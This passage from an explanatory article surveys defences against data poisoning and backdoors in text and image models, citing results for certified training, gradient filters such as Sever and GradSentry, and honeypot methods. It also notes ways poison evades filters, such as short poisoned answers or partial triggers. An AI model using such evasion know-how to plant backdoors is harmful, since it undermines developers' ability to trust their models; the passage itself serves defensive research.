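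On a task with only handwritten ones and sevens, Rose and Oprea's method kept a certified accuracy of over 45% with 2% of the data poisoned. An earlier method that adds noise but gives every model the full dataset lost all certified accuracy at a much lower poisoning rate. Rose and Oprea's method needed 10,000 models for the handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The benefit of noise disappears quickly as the allowed changes grow. On the full digit dataset, doubling the permitted distance from 1 to 2 left the certificate little better than with random sampling alone. An odd phrase in a prompt is not a small change in this sense, and Rose and Oprea tested only small images.

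A robust loss can change the lead but not the divergence bound. It might help when the developer randomises labels, because these losses have their best guarantees under uniform label noise. Rose and Oprea found that label noise improved certificates only on two-class tasks, because it damaged the models too much on the others. They did not test whether a robust loss would repair that damage.

### Judging examples by their gradients

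Removing the poison first and training one model takes less compute than training several, but well-written poison looks like genuine data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 genuine mathematics problems and applied three text anomaly detectors and a language model as judge. Most configurations detected none of the poisoned examples. Filters based on the model's own probabilities, such as the one in Hölder-DPO, miss poison to which the model assigns high probability.

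An example's gradient measures both the direction and the strength of its effect on the parameters. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) apply their filter for estimating a mean to these gradients. They train a model, remove the examples whose gradients lie furthest from the average along the direction of greatest variation, then retrain and repeat.

The Sever paper tested defences on 4,137 emails from the company Enron, adding 1% of bad examples to make a spam filter less accurate. Across 96 versions of the attack, Sever's highest error was 7.3%, while the other defences' highest errors ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. The error on clean data was 3%. One of the other defences removed the examples with the highest loss. It failed because coordinated bad examples often end up with a lower loss than genuine ones, an effect called masking. In some regression tests, defences of this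 kind did worse than no defence because they mostly removed good data.

In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) replace the average gradient at every training step with a robust estimate of the mean gradient. This requires knowing the proportion of contaminated data or having a way to guess it. In a linear regression with 10% outliers, the method's error stayed roughly constant as the dimension grew, while the error of an estimator with Huber's loss increased. Their theory requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction, so it doesn't cover large networks with redundant parameters.

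Sever's guarantee extends to networks but offers little protection against backdoors. If the variance of the clean gradients is at most σ² in every direction, Sever finds parameters at which the average clean gradient is at most of order σ√ε, whatever the dimension. A backdoored model can satisfy this bound perfectly, because the bound covers only clean data. Small groups of bad examples are also hard to detect, because 200 among 100,000 would double the variance in some direction only if their gradients were about 22 times the typical size in that direction.

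*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each example separately, using the gradient of the language model's output layer. This gradient is a matrix, and the score measures how evenly its strength is spread over its 16 largest singular values, which give its size in different directions. The method discards examples with a high spread. In tests on Llama-2-7B with 10% of the data poisoned, it cut attack success from between 50% and 99.5% to zero in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. The filter took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. On WebQA, the hardest dataset, nearly half of the examples it discarded were clean, which amounted to roughly 9% of all clean examples.

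The poisoned answers may have been unusually easy to find because each ended with an invitation to click on a malicious link. Each answer token adds one simple term to the gradient matrix, so a longer answer can spread its gradient over more directions than a short one. The score may therefore partly measure length, in which case a poisoned answer as short as the correct one would be harder to detect.

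A robust loss can hinder gradient filters by making the gradient of an improbable planted label too small to stand out. Sever has a similar problem with its own loss. Some poisoned emails had zero gradient until the filter had removed others, so the filter needed a third round on six of the attacks with 3% poison. A developer who wants both defences should train with the robust loss but compute the filter's gradients with cross-entropy. The filter also has to run before the model memorises the poison, since a perfectly fitted example has almost no gradient under either loss.

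### Examples that are learned too easily

The honeypot defence makes use of GCE's tendency to speed up an easy backdoor. Tang and colleagues train their small first-layer classifier, the honeypot, with q = 0.5. After one pass through the data, they begin training the main classifier and compute for each example

W = honeypot's loss on the example / recent average loss of the main classifier.

They use the example only if W exceeds 0.1. If the main classifier's average loss is 0.5, this rule drops every example whose label the honeypot gives a probability above 95%. They discard the honeypot after training.

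The table gives attack success rates in per cent for RoBERTa-base. SST-2 and IMDb contain film reviews, and OLID contains offensive and inoffensive posts.

| Trigger | SST-2, no defence | SST-2 | IMDb | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | 100 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 11.5 |
| Added sentence | 100 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Biblical style | 100 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 29.2 |
| Sentence structure | 100 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 28.4 |
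| Average clean accuracy | 94.4 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 83.3 |

An ordinary classifier gets about 6% of SST-2 reviews wrong even without poisoning, so the defence removes nearly all the effect of added words and sentences there. Triggers based on style or sentence structure are harder to defend against, but the next best defence allowed about 60% success with them on SST-2. Tang and colleagues also tried to make the trigger harder to learn by using fewer poisoned examples, labelling half of them correctly, or including only part of the trigger. Combining all three raised attack success to 24.9%.

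The rule is the opposite of a redescending loss, but it also discards clean data if the threshold is too strict. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced accuracy on SST-2 from 93.7% to 83.5%, and raising it to 0.8 reduced accuracy to 67.1%.

Early in training, Li, Koren and colleagues reverse the gradient whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 61% for its given label. This keeps clean examples near that loss, while strongly poisoned ones still fall below it. They then take the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and train the network to get them wrong, which can break the link between trigger and label even if most of the poisoned examples remain in the data. On CIFAR-10, average attack success over ten attacks fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. With no poison present, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

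### Low weight at both ends

Some triggers are learned early and others late, so one could reduce the weight of labels whose probability p is very low or very high, for example by multiplying the cross-entropy gradient by p^q(1 − p)^s. The loss that Hölder-DPO actually trains on already has this form, with s = 1.

Such a weight is unlikely to stop a backdoor by itself. It is highest at p = q/(q + s), which is one half if the exponents are equal. With two labels, an attack succeeds once the probability of the attacker's label passes one half, so the weight starts to fall only after the attack has succeeded. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring ease of learning in a separate classifier, and Li, Koren and colleagues avoid it by reversing what the network has learned.

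Two separate tests can work better than one formula. Guo and colleagues keep an image only if its label matches the class it most resembles in the network's internal features. Like a redescending loss, this test drops labels that contradict what the network has learned. They also compare each image's features with those of about ten verified images per class and make the network unlearn images that are too far from them. They tested three attacks on CIFAR-10. With 5% poison, the label test caught 98% of the poisoned images in the attack that used cover samples but at most 1% in the other two. With 0.3% poison, the distance test caught 97% or more in those two attacks but only 7% in the one with cover samples. Together, the tests caught between 86% and 100% in every case and wrongly flagged 2–3% of the clean images. With only one verified image per class, they wrongly flagged 7% of the clean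 images, and accuracy fell from 92% to 87%.

The clean data lost at the low end are rare cases and new skills, such as the letter puzzles that the loss −p failed to teach. Those lost at the high end are mostly routine examples, which a model can often spare, but some teach simple rules that the developer wants the model to learn. For example, a bank may want its assistant to give a fixed legal notice whenever a customer mentions a disputed payment. A few hundred examples of that rule have the same structure as a backdoor, because a distinctive phrase always leads to the same response. The developer can't tell from the loss or the gradients who wrote the examples, so someone has to check the flagged ones or supply verified ones.
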